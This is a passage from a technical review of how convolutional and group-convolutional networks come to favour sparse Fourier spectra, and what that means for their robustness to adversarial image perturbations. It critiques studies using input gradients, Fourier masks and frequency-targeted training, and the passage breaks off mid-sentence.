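The input gradient has a separate value at every frequency, so it can show whether a network uses one coefficient in a frequency band or all of them, which an ℓ2 margin in that band cannot. Lawrence, Georgiev and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Linear Equivariant Networks*, measured such gradients at individual training examples in small ReLU networks. They had first extended Gunasekar and colleagues' theorem from shifts to other symmetries, and measured sparsity in the coordinates that this extension requires.

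### Convolution over rotations and reflections

An ordinary convolution layer compares its filter with the image at every possible shift. A group convolution makes the same comparison for other symmetries, such as rotations. A group is a set of transformations that includes the reverse of each one and the combined result of any two. For example, a square has a group of eight symmetries: four rotations, including the one that changes nothing, and four reflections.

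A signal on this group is a list of eight numbers, one for each symmetry. Convolving it with a filter w gives

h(g) = Σᵤ w(u) · x(gu), with u running over the eight symmetries,

where gu is the symmetry that results from combining g and u. If the symmetries are shifts, gu is simply the sum of two shifts, and the formula describes ordinary circular convolution.

Two shifts give the same result in either order, but a quarter turn followed by a left-right flip differs from the flip followed by the turn. For shifts, the Fourier transform reduces convolution to one multiplication of numbers per frequency, and the order of that multiplication doesn't matter either. Rotations and reflections together require some matrix coefficients, because the product of two matrices can depend on their order. For the eight symmetries of a square, the transform turns a function's eight values into four numbers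 and one 2 by 2 matrix.

To find that matrix, we write each symmetry as the 2 by 2 matrix that moves the points of the plane, multiply it by the signal's value at that symmetry, and add the results. For example, a signal might be 1 for the symmetry that changes nothing and for the up-down flip, and 0 for the other six. The first symmetry's matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the flip's has rows (1, 0) and (0, −1), so their sum has rows (2, 0) and (0, 0).

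This coefficient has one nonzero entry, but only because of the choice of axes. Turning the axes by 45 degrees makes all four entries equal 1 and raises the sum of their magnitudes from 2 to 4. The singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches the plane along its principal directions, are 2 and 0 in both cases. They are therefore a better measure of sparsity, and a spectrum is sparse if it has few nonzero singular values.

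The network's layers lead to the same measure. If two layers contribute matrices whose product is M, the smallest possible sum of their squared entries is twice the sum of M's singular values. With L layers, each singular value σ contributes in proportion to σ^(2/L), as the magnitude of each Fourier coefficient did for shifts.

Lawrence and colleagues proved that gradient descent on a linear group-convolutional network with L layers and full-width filters converges in direction to a stationary point of the problem

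minimise (Σ σ^(2/L))^(L/2), subject to yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ ≥ 1 for every i.

The sum includes the singular values of all the coefficients, counting each singular value of an n by n matrix n times. This sum is a Schatten norm, called the "group Fourier norm" here for clarity. Training must meet much the same conditions as in the original theorem. If the order in which the symmetries are applied never matters, every coefficient is a single number whose only singular value is its magnitude, and the problem is the same as for shifts.

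### Linear networks on the digits 1 and 5

Lawrence and colleagues tested the theorem on MNIST images of the digits 1 and 5. They used a mathematical group of 6,272 transformations, which combines the 784 shifts of a 28 by 28 image with the eight symmetries of the square. They trained three-layer linear networks of three types (group-convolutional, convolutional and fully connected) and tracked the group Fourier norm of the weight vector w over 100 epochs. All three networks fitted the training images perfectly, and the group-convolutional one had the smallest norm, as expected from the theorem.

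A test on random data shows the sparsity more directly. It used the group of 60 rotations and reflections of a regular 30-sided polygon, for which the Fourier transform has four single coefficients and fourteen 2 by 2 matrices. The trained group-convolutional network had most of its weight in a few of these matrices. The entries within each matrix were roughly equal, which suggests a single large singular value. The fully connected network showed no such concentration, but the convolutional network showed some, which Lawrence and colleagues attribute to the similarity between its Fourier coefficients and those of the polygon's group.

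Lawrence and colleagues present the MNIST result as curves that rank the networks, but they don't discuss the size of the differences. The scale of the weights could also affect the ranking. Under the exponential loss, all three weight vectors keep growing, so a network with a smaller margin can have a smaller norm without being sparser. Dividing each norm by the network's smallest margin would correct for this, but the paper does not mention doing so when it describes the experiments. The plots of the same weights before the Fourier transform provide a partial check, because a smaller scale alone would lower the norm both before and after the transform.

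Lawrence and colleagues also did not compute the smallest norm among all weights that fit the data. Faghri and colleagues could do so for two layers, but the three-layer problem is not convex, so its minimum is much harder to find.

### Gradients of three nonlinear networks

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. If a perturbation δ does not turn any ReLU on or off, the output changes by exactly ⟨g, δ⟩, where g is the input gradient. Lawrence and colleagues computed this gradient at every training example and averaged the gradients' group Fourier norms. They did this for three group-convolutional networks and compared each with a convolutional and a fully connected network.

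| | Polygon network | Pooled image network | Spherical network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetries | Rotations and reflections of a 30-sided polygon | Shifts, quarter turns and reflections of an image | All rotations of a sphere |
| Training data | Ten random vectors of 60 numbers | MNIST digits 0 and 5 | MNIST digits 0 and 5, projected onto a sphere and rotated |
| Last layer | Linear | Pooling | Fully connected |
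| Loss | Exponential | Exponential | Cross-entropy |
| Epochs shown | 1,000 | 300 | About 80 |

Lawrence and colleagues report the linear pattern in all three cases, with a lower average norm for the group-convolutional network than for the networks it is compared with. They are most cautious about the pooled network, saying only that it "seems to" follow the pattern. As with the linear networks, they plot the norms but do not measure how far the nonlinear networks are from the linear solution. A linear group-convolutional network trained on the same ten vectors would have been a simple reference for the polygon network.

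The polygon network is closest to the theory, since it differs from a linear network only in its ReLUs. The main text describes its ten data vectors as independent draws from a normal distribution, but the caption of the loss curve describes them as ten distinct frequencies. If the caption is right, some of the sparsity could come from the data, although the other two networks would have the same advantage.

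The spherical network departs from the theory in several ways. Its first layer is fixed and turns the image on the sphere into a signal on the group of rotations. The network then has two trained group convolutions, with 20 and 100 channels, followed by the fully connected layer. Lawrence and colleagues switched to the cross-entropy loss because the network failed to learn the training data with the exponential loss. They also calculated the norm separately for each of 20 channels and averaged the results.

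The fixed layer limits what we can conclude from the spherical result about perturbations of an image. The gradient is taken with respect to that layer's output, so it measures sensitivity to changes in the features, and a small change to the image could alter many features at once. The spherical network also discards high frequencies by design, keeping components up to degree 5 at first and only up to degree 3 later. If the degree-3 limit prevents it from using components that the other two networks can use, its low norm is partly due to its architecture rather than training.

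Of the three networks, only the pooled one takes ordinary MNIST images as input. Its final pooling step gives an image and its shifted, rotated or reflected copies the same output. The theorem does not cover this design. Removing the ReLUs would not produce a useful linear network for comparison, because a linear classifier that ignores all shifts can respond only to average brightness.

For other kinds of input, a linear network whose output is unchanged by a symmetry can still be useful, but it has a different bias. *On the Implicit Bias of Linear Equivariant Steerable Networks* (Chen and Zhu, 2023) studies linear networks that build the symmetry into every layer and the output, and proves that training leads to the largest-margin classifier among those that respect the symmetry. Under a further assumption, this is equivalent to training on transformed copies of every example. The result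 does not address sparsity, so neither theorem obviously implies a low norm in the pooled network.

### Ordinary convolutional networks in the comparison

The sparsity prediction concerns convolutional networks and ordinary Fourier coefficients, but the plots measure all three networks, including the convolutional one, in the coordinates of the larger group. This gives the group-convolutional network an advantage, because its training favours sparsity in those coordinates. A convolutional ReLU network could have the sparsest gradient of the three in ordinary Fourier coefficients and still rank second or third in the plots.

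The two kinds of sparsity are related but different. With shifts, quarter turns and reflections, one matrix can combine up to eight ordinary frequencies that the rotations and reflections map to one another. A gradient with a single nonzero singular value may therefore use all eight.

The convolutional network used for comparison also differs from a practical image network. In the linear experiments, Lawrence and colleagues define "CNN" as a network that convolves over a single cycle of shifts, with as many shifts as the input has entries. Taken literally, this definition makes an image one long ring of numbers, in which vertically adjacent pixels are far apart.

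The evidence for the sparsity prediction is thus an analogy from rotations and reflections to shifts. Even with ReLUs, a network built around rotations and reflections had sparser gradients in the matching Fourier coordinates than networks built differently. It is reasonable to expect the same for shifts, which are the simpler case. On CIFAR-10, ReLU networks with full-width filters had sparser gradients than those with fully connected layers, which supports this expectation. Neither result extends to small filters, which Lawrence and colleagues list as an open problem.

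In their abstract, Lawrence and colleagues write that nonlinear networks "locally capture similar regularization patterns". This is a fair description if "similar" means that the architectures rank in the same order. In their conference slides, they write more cautiously that nonlinear networks "may" locally have the same bias. In the main text, they make the stronger claim that the results "remain valid" with ReLUs, though they add that this might not hold in more general settings. The experiments do not support this claim, because the theorem predicts convergence to a stationary point of a particular optimization problem, and a lower norm than in two other networks is compatible with that prediction but does not test it.

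### Sparse gradients and robustness

Lawrence and colleagues did not attack any of their networks, and their results provide little evidence for or against the maximality prediction. Even for linear networks, Corollary 2 holds with two layers but not with three. For example, suppose two weight vectors fit the training data with the same margin, and their Fourier coefficients have magnitudes (1.5, 0) and (0.7, 0.7). The sums are 1.5 and 1.4, so the second vector has the larger Fourier-ℓ∞ radius. Raising each magnitude to the power 2/3 before adding gives 1.31 and 1.58, so the three-layer objective prefers the first vector, which is sparser but less robust.

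Averaging the norms over the examples also hides whether their gradients contain the same frequencies. If each of ten gradients contained only one frequency, the average norm would be the same whether they all shared that frequency or each had a different one. If the frequencies were different, the network as a whole would depend on ten frequencies, and a perturbation that switches some of its ReLUs could make the output for one image sensitive to frequencies that previously mattered only for others.

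A network on four pixels shows how much this can reduce the radius. Let s be an image's Fourier coefficient at frequency 0 and t its coefficient at frequency 2, and let the network's output be

s − 10 · max(0, t − 0.1).

If all four pixels equal 1/2, then s = 1 and t = 0, so the second term is inactive and the output is 1. The gradient is the constant vector (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2), which has only a frequency-0 component and a Fourier ℓ1 norm of 1. The formula for linear classifiers, applied to this gradient, gives a Fourier-ℓ∞ radius of 1.

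The actual radius is less than a fifth of that. Lowering s by ε and raising t by ε activates the second term once ε exceeds 0.1, and the output reaches zero at ε = 2/11, or about 0.18. When the second term is active, the gradient is still nonzero at only two of the four frequencies, but its Fourier ℓ1 norm is 11.

Gradients at unmodified training examples cannot reveal such a jump. Recomputing the norm at the perturbed images an attack finds would show how much it grows on the way to the decision boundary.

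## Frequencies a network needs and frequencies that attacks exploit

Another way to find which frequencies matter for an image is to remove as many as possible without changing the network's prediction. This method uses the network's output directly, so it does not assume that the network is nearly linear around the image. Repeating the procedure on an attacked image gives the frequencies that preserve the wrong prediction.

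In *Frequency maps reveal the correlation between Adversarial Attacks and Implicit Bias*, Basile, Karantzas and colleagues (2023) compared the frequencies a network needs with those that attacks exploit, for thousands of images. They found a correlation, which they interpret as a link between a network's implicit bias and its vulnerability to attack.

### Two masks for each image

The method adapts one from Karantzas, Besier and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding robustness and generalization of artificial neural networks through Fourier masks*. A mask M has a value between 0 and 1 for every Fourier coefficient in each colour channel, and it turns an image x into

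x_M = Re(F⁻¹(M · Fx)),

where the dot multiplies each coefficient by its mask value and Re discards the imaginary part. A value of 0 removes a frequency and a value of 1 leaves it unchanged. No mask can amplify a frequency or shift its phase.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 Fourier coefficients, each with its own mask value. Because only the real part of the filtered image is kept, the result depends only on the average of the two mask values in each conjugate pair, which leaves 1,542 adjustable values.

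Basile and colleagues froze the weights of a ResNet-20, a small convolutional network with 92.29 per cent test accuracy, and trained a separate mask for each image to minimise

cross-entropy loss of the filtered image + λ · Σ M[k].

The first term is small when the network outputs the required label. The second is an ℓ1 penalty that pushes every mask value towards zero, with λ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10. Each image that the network classified correctly got an "essential" mask, trained on the original image and its correct label. If an attack on that image succeeded, the image also got an "adversarial" mask, trained on the attacked version and the wrong label.

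The researchers used three attacks, PGD, DeepFool and Fast Minimum Norm (FMN), and measured perturbations in the spatial ℓ∞ norm for all of them. PGD had a budget of 8/255. DeepFool and FMN have no fixed budget and search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.

In the earlier study, Karantzas and colleagues trained masks for VGG11, an 11-layer convolutional network, on greyscale photographs from five ImageNet classes. The masks had to keep the network's loss close to its value for the unfiltered image. Very few frequencies were enough to do this, and the filtered images looked like unrecognisable textures. When the researchers instead removed those frequencies, people could still recognise the images, but the network's performance fell by about 45 per cent.

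### Measuring the correlation

Basile and colleagues compared the essential and adversarial masks in three ways.

Cosine similarity compares the two masks of a single image. It is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths, and it cannot be negative here because mask values are never negative. If both masks keep the same number of coefficients at full strength, it equals the share of kept coefficients they have in common.

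SVCCA compares the two whole sets of masks. It reduces each set to its main directions of variation, then searches for linear combinations that match across the two sets, so it detects only linear relationships.

Intrinsic-dimension correlation can also detect nonlinear ones. Basile, Acevedo and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Dimension Correlation*, define it using the smallest number of coordinates that can describe a dataset. Points on a spiral, for example, have dimension 1 even though they lie in a plane. If X and Y are the two sets of masks, and X⊕Y joins the two masks of each image into one longer list, the coefficient is

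(dim X + dim Y − dim(X⊕Y)) / max(dim X, dim Y).

For unrelated sets, the joint dimension is the sum of the two dimensions, so the coefficient is 0. For the two coordinates of points on a spiral, the linear correlation was about 0, but this coefficient was 0.98.

A permutation test provides a P-value by shuffling the pairings, usually 100 times, and counting how often the shuffled data have a lower joint dimension than the real pairs. With 100 shuffles, the lowest possible P-value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

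The table gives the results, including those for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The cosine similarities are means with standard deviations.

| Network and images | Attack | Cosine similarity | SVCCA | Intrinsic-dimension correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | FMN | 0.49 ± 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| | PGD | 0.49 ± 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| | DeepFool | 0.48 ± 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.62 |
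| ResNet-18, Imagenette | FMN | 0.60 ± 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| | PGD | 0.60 ± 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| | DeepFool | 0.59 ± 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| ViT-B/16, Imagenette | FMN | 0.56 ± 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| | PGD | 0.53 ± 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| | DeepFool | 0.53 ± 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.56 |

The P-value was 0.01 in every row. The Imagenette masks had 224 by 224 values per channel, and the researchers averaged them down to 32 by 32 before comparing them. This averaging makes masks that keep neighbouring but different frequencies look more alike, which may explain the higher cosine similarities.

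The correlations for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, were only slightly lower than those for ResNet-18. Convolution is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, even though Caro and colleagues found that the spectra of PGD perturbations differ between types of layer.

The intrinsic-dimension correlation also changed little with the size of the attack. It was 0.59, 0.53 and 0.60 at PGD budgets of 1/255, 3/255 and 8/255, and the attack succeeded on 68.56, 99.78 and 100 per cent of images, respectively. The P-value at 3/255 was 0.04, so about three of 100 shuffled sets had a lower joint dimension than the correctly paired masks.

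### Images and classes as common causes

The correlation may come from the image the two masks share, rather than from anything the network has learned about frequency. An attacked image is almost identical to the original, and the adversarial mask filters the whole image, including what the attack left unchanged. A mask value affects the output more where the image has a large coefficient, so both masks may favour the image's strongest frequencies. Basile and colleagues attribute the wide spread of cosine similarities to the features of individual images.

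The class of the image is another possible cause. Karantzas and colleagues found that a linear classifier could separate their essential masks by class, but not after they shuffled the labels. Images of one class therefore have similar essential masks. If attacks also tend to push a given class towards the same few wrong labels, the adversarial masks will be similar within each class too.

The paper that introduced the intrinsic-dimension measure shows how strong a class effect can be. Basile and colleagues took the internal representations that nine networks computed for ImageNet images and paired each image with a random other image of the same class. The coefficient still averaged 0.62, within the range of the mask results. When they shuffled the images without regard to class, it averaged 0.17 and reached 0.39 for one network, although the pairs were then unrelated. The comparison is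 loose because representations are not masks, but it suggests that shuffling the masks within each class would be a useful control, showing how much of the correlation depends on the individual image. The permutation test cannot separate the effects of image and class because it breaks both links at once.

The coefficient is also hard to interpret as an amount, since it was only 0.67 in a synthetic test where four variables completely determined four others. Basile and colleagues plausibly take the gap between the mask results for SVCCA and for intrinsic dimension as a sign of a nonlinear relationship, but the two measures have different scales, and the gap does not measure nonlinearity.

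### Sparse masks without sparse weights

The sparsity prediction is about the network's weights or input gradients, whereas the penalty makes the masks sparse by design. The three classifiers from the worked example, which all give the four-pixel image (1, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3) an output of 1, show that these two kinds of sparsity need not occur together.

A linear classifier's output is a sum of contributions from each frequency, and the mask scales each contribution separately. Keeping a frequency adds a penalty of λ, so it is worthwhile only if the frequency's contribution lowers the loss by more than λ. The table gives the best masks for the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−output)), at two values of λ.

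| Weights | Contribution of each frequency | Best mask, λ = 0.1 | Best mask, λ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Single-pixel | (1/2, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| Proportional | (3/4, 1/12, 1/12, 1/12) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |

At λ = 0.1 all three classifiers get the same mask, although the flat weights use one frequency and the single-pixel weights use all four equally. The image, like a photograph, has most of its energy at the lowest frequencies, and this alone is enough to make the mask sparse.

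Masks could still provide evidence about sparsity if experimenters compared different networks using the same images and penalties. The linear theory suggests that a network with full-width filters should need fewer frequencies than a fully connected one. This comparison is also necessary to establish an implicit bias, because experimenters cannot tell from one trained network per architecture which other possible solutions training did not produce.

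Calling the frequencies "essential" is also questionable because training a mask, like an attack, is a search for an input that produces a chosen label. With about 1,500 adjustable values on CIFAR-10, the search might find an unusual combination of frequencies that gives the right label even if the network does not normally rely on them. The unrecognisable textures in the earlier study are consistent with this. Training masks to make the network give a random wrong label to an unmodified image would test this explanation. If such masks were just as sparse, sparsity would be weak evidence of how the network normally classifies images.

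A spatial ℓ∞ budget also affects the perturbation's spectrum, as it does for the sign attack on linear networks, and none of the three attacks limits each Fourier coefficient separately. The correlations therefore do not directly test the maximality prediction. Masks might be more informative for the Fourier-ℓ∞ attack, because its perturbations have nearly equal magnitude at every frequency and their spectrum shows almost nothing about which frequencies make the attack succeed.

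### Masks that undo attacks

Karantzas and colleagues found that applying an original image's mask to its attacked version restored the network's original performance. The mask may do this by removing the frequencies the attack exploits. But each mask was trained using the correct label of the same image, so it may instead steer the network towards that label.

Basile and colleagues avoided this problem by training one mask per class. The mask for cats, for example, was trained to preserve the label of real cat images and to restore the original label of attacked images that the network had mistaken for cats. At test time, the network's first prediction determines which mask is applied, and the network then classifies the filtered image to give the final prediction. The table shows the resulting accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

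| Test images | No mask | Masks trained with FMN | Masks trained with PGD | Masks trained with DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 92 | 83 | 74 | 82 |
| FMN attack | 4 | 78 | 72 | 78 |
| PGD attack | 0 | 43 | 54 | 44 |
| DeepFool attack | 0 | 77 | 71 | 78 |

The masks worked much better against FMN and DeepFool than against PGD. This is probably because the first two attacks stop just past the decision boundary, where a small change can move the image back across it, while PGD uses its whole budget to go further. All the attacks targeted the network without its masks. Basile and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with access to the masks could produce perturbations that fool the whole system, so these accuracies do not measure robustness in the usual sense.

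### Filtering the perturbation alone

Filtering only the perturbation and leaving the image intact is a more direct way to find the frequencies an attack exploits. Chen and colleagues did the equivalent in their 2025 comparison of architectures by combining the frequencies below a cut-off from an attacked CIFAR-10 image with the frequencies above it from the original. Because the Fourier transform is linear, the result is the original image plus the low-frequency part of the perturbation. Swapping the two images adds only the high-frequency part.

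The swaps confirmed that middle and high frequencies did most of the damage to a ResNet-18 with standard training. Low and middle frequencies did most of the damage to an adversarially trained ResNet-18. Karantzas and colleagues saw a similar shift in their masks. The masks had more energy at low frequencies for an adversarially trained network and its attacked images than for a standard network and the originals.

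Chen and colleagues did not report this swap for transformers, but they tested low-pass filtering on both original and attacked images. Their main attack was PGD with 20 steps and a spatial ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. With only the lowest frequencies left, four convolutional networks were about equally accurate on original and attacked images, while three transformers were already 10 to 20 points less accurate on the attacked ones. Three other attacks, one with an ℓ2 constraint, gave a similar pattern. But the correlation between the masks was nearly the same for a ResNet and a transformer.

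### Training networks to rely on chosen frequencies

All these measurements describe networks after training. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested whether relying on particular frequencies causes robustness. They began with seven ResNet-18 networks that earlier training had made more robust by matching their internal representations to human brain activity, using a different visual region for each network. Four other networks, including an ordinary baseline, served as controls.

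The researchers attacked each network using PGD with a spatial ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and measured how the energy of successful perturbations was distributed across six frequency bands. For the ten networks other than the baseline, they compared the change in each band from the baseline with the gain in robustness. The rank correlation was 0.98 for the band from 28 to 56 cycles per image, which people depend on to recognise objects. It was 0.87 for frequencies below 3.5 cycles and −0.81 for the highest band, from 56 to 112 cycles.

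If these shifts caused the robustness, imposing them directly should reproduce it. Shao and colleagues trained new ResNet-18 networks on 50 ImageNet classes and altered 30 or 50 per cent of the training images. They kept the magnitude of every Fourier coefficient in these images but randomised the phases outside a chosen band, which destroys recognisable structure at those frequencies. They trained five networks for each condition and attacked them at seven budgets from 1/255 to 7/255.

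The perturbation spectra confirmed that the networks had come to rely more on the chosen bands, but the effects on robustness did not match the correlations:

- Favouring the 28 to 56 cycle band made networks less robust, and more so when 50 per cent of the images were altered.
- Favouring low frequencies left robustness unchanged or improved it slightly.
- Favouring both together made networks less robust than the baseline.

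The paper's methods section gives the filter's centre as 2^4.5, or about 23 cycles. A filter centred there falls to half strength at 16 and 32 cycles and covers little of the intended band. This complicates the first result, because either the printed value is a mistake or the training favoured a lower band than planned.

The low-frequency result does not depend on this. In a separate comparison with closely matched training, Shao and colleagues produced two networks with larger low-frequency shifts than the brain-matched networks, one about twice as large and the other up to four times as large. The first was no more robust than any of the seven brain-matched networks. The second was only as robust as a brain-matched network with a minimal shift. So although frequency use correlated almost perfectly with robustness, a shift toward low frequencies was not enough to produce that robustness.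 This is also a reason for caution about the weaker correlations between masks.

The linear theory suggests a weak effect. Reversing the signs of a linear classifier's weights in a checkerboard pattern swaps their low and high frequencies but leaves the dual norms for spatial and Fourier-ℓ∞ attacks unchanged. The swap can therefore change robustness only through y⟨w, x⟩, which depends on how well the new frequencies separate the classes.

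## Which assumptions of the theory fail in trained networks

The linear argument for Fourier-ℓ∞ robustness has two steps. First, gradient descent drives a two-layer linear convolutional network towards the weights with the smallest Fourier ℓ1 norm. Second, by duality, the smallest norm gives the largest possible robustness radius. Practical networks violate the assumptions behind both steps. Some of these violations could explain the standard CIFAR-10 network's poor result under the Fourier-ℓ∞ attack, while others probably have only a modest effect.

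### When the input gradient determines the radius

In an appendix, Faghri and colleagues extend the duality step to nonlinear networks that are locally linear. Suppose that a network's output φ is exactly linear around a training image x, out to some distance ξ. For every perturbation with ‖δ‖ < ξ,

φ(x + δ) = φ(x) + ⟨g, δ⟩,

where g is the input gradient at x. An attacker with a budget ε below ξ can then lower yφ(x) by at most ε‖g‖\*, exactly as for a linear classifier with weights g. The image keeps its label as long as yφ(x) > ε‖g‖\*, so

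radius = yφ(x) / ‖g‖\*, provided that this value is below ξ.

For Fourier-ℓ∞ attacks, ‖g‖\* is the Fourier ℓ1 norm of the input gradient. A gradient concentrated on few frequencies therefore helps a nonlinear network the way sparse weights help a linear one, but only within the distance ξ.

In a ReLU network, ξ is the size of the smallest perturbation that switches a ReLU on or off. For the earlier four-pixel network with output s − 10 · max(0, t − 0.1), ξ is 0.1, so the lemma guarantees a radius of only 0.1, although the formula gives 1.

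Curvature weakens the guarantee in smooth networks too. Write m for yφ(x) and G for ‖g‖\*, and suppose that the gradient changes by at most H (in the dual norm) per unit of distance. The output can then fall by as much as Gε + Hε²/2, and the guaranteed radius is

2m / (G + √(G² + 2Hm)).

With m = G = 1, the guaranteed radius is 1 for a linear network (H = 0), 0.36 for H = 10 and 0.13 for H = 100. Halving the gradient norm would double the radius for the linear network, but would raise it only from 0.132 to 0.137 for H = 100. Training could therefore make a strongly curved network's gradients very sparse while barely improving its robustness.

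Faghri and colleagues note that the extreme case is gradient masking, where the gradient is almost zero near the data but the higher derivatives are large. The formula then greatly overestimates the network's radius.

Even if a trained network were perfectly linear around each image, the prediction of maximal robustness would not follow. A linear network has a single weight vector, so reducing its norm increases the radius at every training image at once, whereas a nonlinear network has a different gradient at each image. The last step of the appendix's proof assumes that the gradient norm is constant near the data. To be maximally robust, a nonlinear network would have to maximise the smallest ratio of output to gradient norm over all training images, and the linear theorem gives no reason to expect standard training to do this.

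### Small weights can make a ReLU network fragile

Part of the first step still holds for nonlinear networks. Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li proved in 2020 that, once the loss is low enough, gradient descent on many nonlinear networks heads towards a stationary point of the problem of minimising the total squared weights subject to yᵢφ(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example. Their result requires a homogeneous network, in which doubling every weight multiplies the output by a fixed power of 2. ReLU networks without biases qualify, but shortcuts and normalisation layers generally break the condition, and a WideResNet has both. Gunasekar and colleagues explain that, without homogeneity, requiring a margin of 1 and requiring a margin of 2 can lead to different classifiers, so the problem no longer determines one solution.

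In a two-layer linear convolutional network, small layer weights imply a small Fourier ℓ1 norm and hence robustness. In a ReLU network they can have the opposite effect. Suppose that m training images are mutually orthogonal and each has length √d. The best linear classifier has weights Σ yᵢxᵢ/d and an ℓ2 radius of √(d/m), which shrinks as the number of images grows. A ReLU network can avoid this by giving each image its own unit:

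φ(x) = Σᵢ yᵢ · max(0, 2⟨xᵢ, x⟩/d − 1).

Each unit responds only to inputs that overlap strongly with its own image. The ℓ2 radius is √d/2 regardless of the number of images. For 100 images, this is five times the linear classifier's radius.

Training does not favour this solution, because the total squared weights grow in proportion to m when images have separate units, but can grow in proportion to only √m when images share them. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) turns this argument into a proof for two-layer ReLU networks and nearly orthogonal data with a fair share of examples in each class. It shows that, at every stationary point of the weight problem, moving the training images a distance on the order of √(d/m) along a single direction is enough to change the labels the network assigns them, even though much more robust networks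 of the same kind exist.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Spencer Frei, Gal Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to clustered data. The trained networks classify new examples well but are still easy to fool, so overfitting is not the cause. The perturbation size that is enough to fool them shrinks as the number of clusters grows, rather than the number of examples.

Both papers study fully connected networks and ℓ2 perturbations, the case in which the linear theory predicts maximal ℓ2 robustness, so the direct counterpart of that prediction is false for ReLU networks on such data. Neither proof covers convolutional networks or Fourier-ℓ∞ attacks, but both describe the same situation as the CIFAR-10 comparison, where adversarial training found much more robust weights than standard training for the same architecture. Nonlinearity seems the departure from the theory most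 likely to explain a gap of that size.

### More than two layers

The duality step does not apply even to linear networks if they have three or more layers. The exponent 2/L is then below 1, so the minimised quantity violates the triangle inequality and is not a norm.

An earlier example showed that the weights that minimise the three-layer objective can be sparser but less robust than others. But if the most robust weights use n frequencies, the minimiser's radius is still at least 1/√n of the maximum for three layers and 1/n for four.

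However, gradient descent may not find the minimiser. For exponents below 1, the conditions for a stationary point in Gunasekar and colleagues' theorem do not restrict the frequencies that the weights leave unused. For the four-pixel image x = (1, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3) from earlier, the weights (3/2, −3/2, 3/2, −3/2) use only frequency 2 and give an output of 1. Their Fourier ℓ1 norm is 3, so their radius is 1/3 instead of the maximal 1. These weights satisfy the three-layer conditions but not the two-layer ones.

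Whether training ends there depends on the starting weights. Suppose that the multiplier at frequency k starts at the same positive value aₖ in every layer. In a two-layer network the growth is exponential, as in the worked example, so the frequency with the largest coefficient in the data always overtakes the others in the end. In a three-layer network, each multiplier grows in proportion to its own square and becomes infinite when the accumulated gradient is

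τ = 1 / (aₖ · (Fx)[k]).

The first frequency to get there dominates. If frequency 2 starts more than three times as large as the others, it dominates frequency 0, and further training never reverses this. Differences this large are common with random starting weights and hundreds of frequencies.

Adding an explicit penalty does not automatically fix this. The theorem behind the penalty experiments relies on convexity, so it does not cover exponents below 1, as Faghri and colleagues point out. In a network with more than two layers, weight decay no longer acts as a Fourier ℓ1 penalty but as a nonconvex penalty with exponent 2/L, where L is the number of layers.

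Depth should therefore increase sparsity but weaken the robustness guarantee. The maximality prediction could fail partly because of depth, even in a network whose gradients are still concentrated on few frequencies.

### Small filters and several channels

Jagadeesan, Razenshteyn and Gunasekar (2021), in *Inductive Bias of Multi-Channel Linear Convolutional Networks with Bounded Weight Norm*, worked out what happens in two-layer linear networks with small filters. For each weight vector w, they asked how small the total squared layer weights can be in a network that computes w. Call this cost R(w). For an input of d pixels and filters K pixels wide, it has a simple form at the two extremes:

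- for K = 1, R(w) = 2√d · ‖w‖₂
- for K = d, R(w) = 2‖Fw‖₁.

A one-pixel filter thus gives the ℓ2 bias of a fully connected network, and a full-width filter gives the Fourier ℓ1 bias. At intermediate widths R(w) lies between the two, with

2√(d/K) · ‖w‖₂ ≤ R(w) ≤ 2√d · ‖w‖₂ and 2‖Fw‖₁ ≤ R(w) ≤ 2√⌈d/K⌉ · ‖Fw‖₁,

where ⌈d/K⌉ is d/K rounded up. For three-pixel filters, R is within a factor of √3 of a multiple of the ℓ2 norm, whatever the length of the input. Networks with small filters should therefore behave much more like fully connected networks than like the network in Corollary 2.

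Jagadeesan and colleagues also proved that R is a norm for every filter width, so it has a dual norm and the duality argument still holds, but for a different attack. Up to a constant factor, the dual norm of a perturbation is the largest Euclidean norm it can have after passing through a K-pixel filter of unit Euclidean norm. A full-width filter can isolate the perturbation's strongest frequency, which gives the Fourier-ℓ∞ norm. A three-pixel filter responds to a broad band of frequencies, so the dual norm measures the perturbation's energy over that band. The weights with the smallest R are maximally robust to perturbations bounded in the dual norm, and these perturbations may differ from the ones the Fourier-ℓ∞ attack produces.

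The four-pixel example shows the transition. When the training set is one image and its negative, gradient descent favours the filter that amplifies the image most, and that filter determines the final weights.

| Filter width | Spectrum of the trained weights | Fourier-ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.75, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.67 |
| 2 | (0.90, 0.15, 0, 0.15) | 0.83 |
| 3 | (0.96, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04) | 0.93 |
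| 4 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |

The bounds also imply that the weights with the smallest R have a Fourier-ℓ∞ radius of at least 1/√⌈d/K⌉ times the maximum, which is 30 per cent for three-pixel filters on a row of 32 pixels. Gradient descent might find weights with a radius below this limit, because for small filters the general theorem of Gunasekar and colleagues guarantees only a stationary point in the layer weights.

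Since R interpolates between the ℓ2 and Fourier ℓ1 norms, it cannot explain why small filters gave the least sparse weights in Ortega Caro and colleagues' linear networks. Their shift towards high frequencies is also puzzling. For two-pixel filters and one channel, Jagadeesan and colleagues found that

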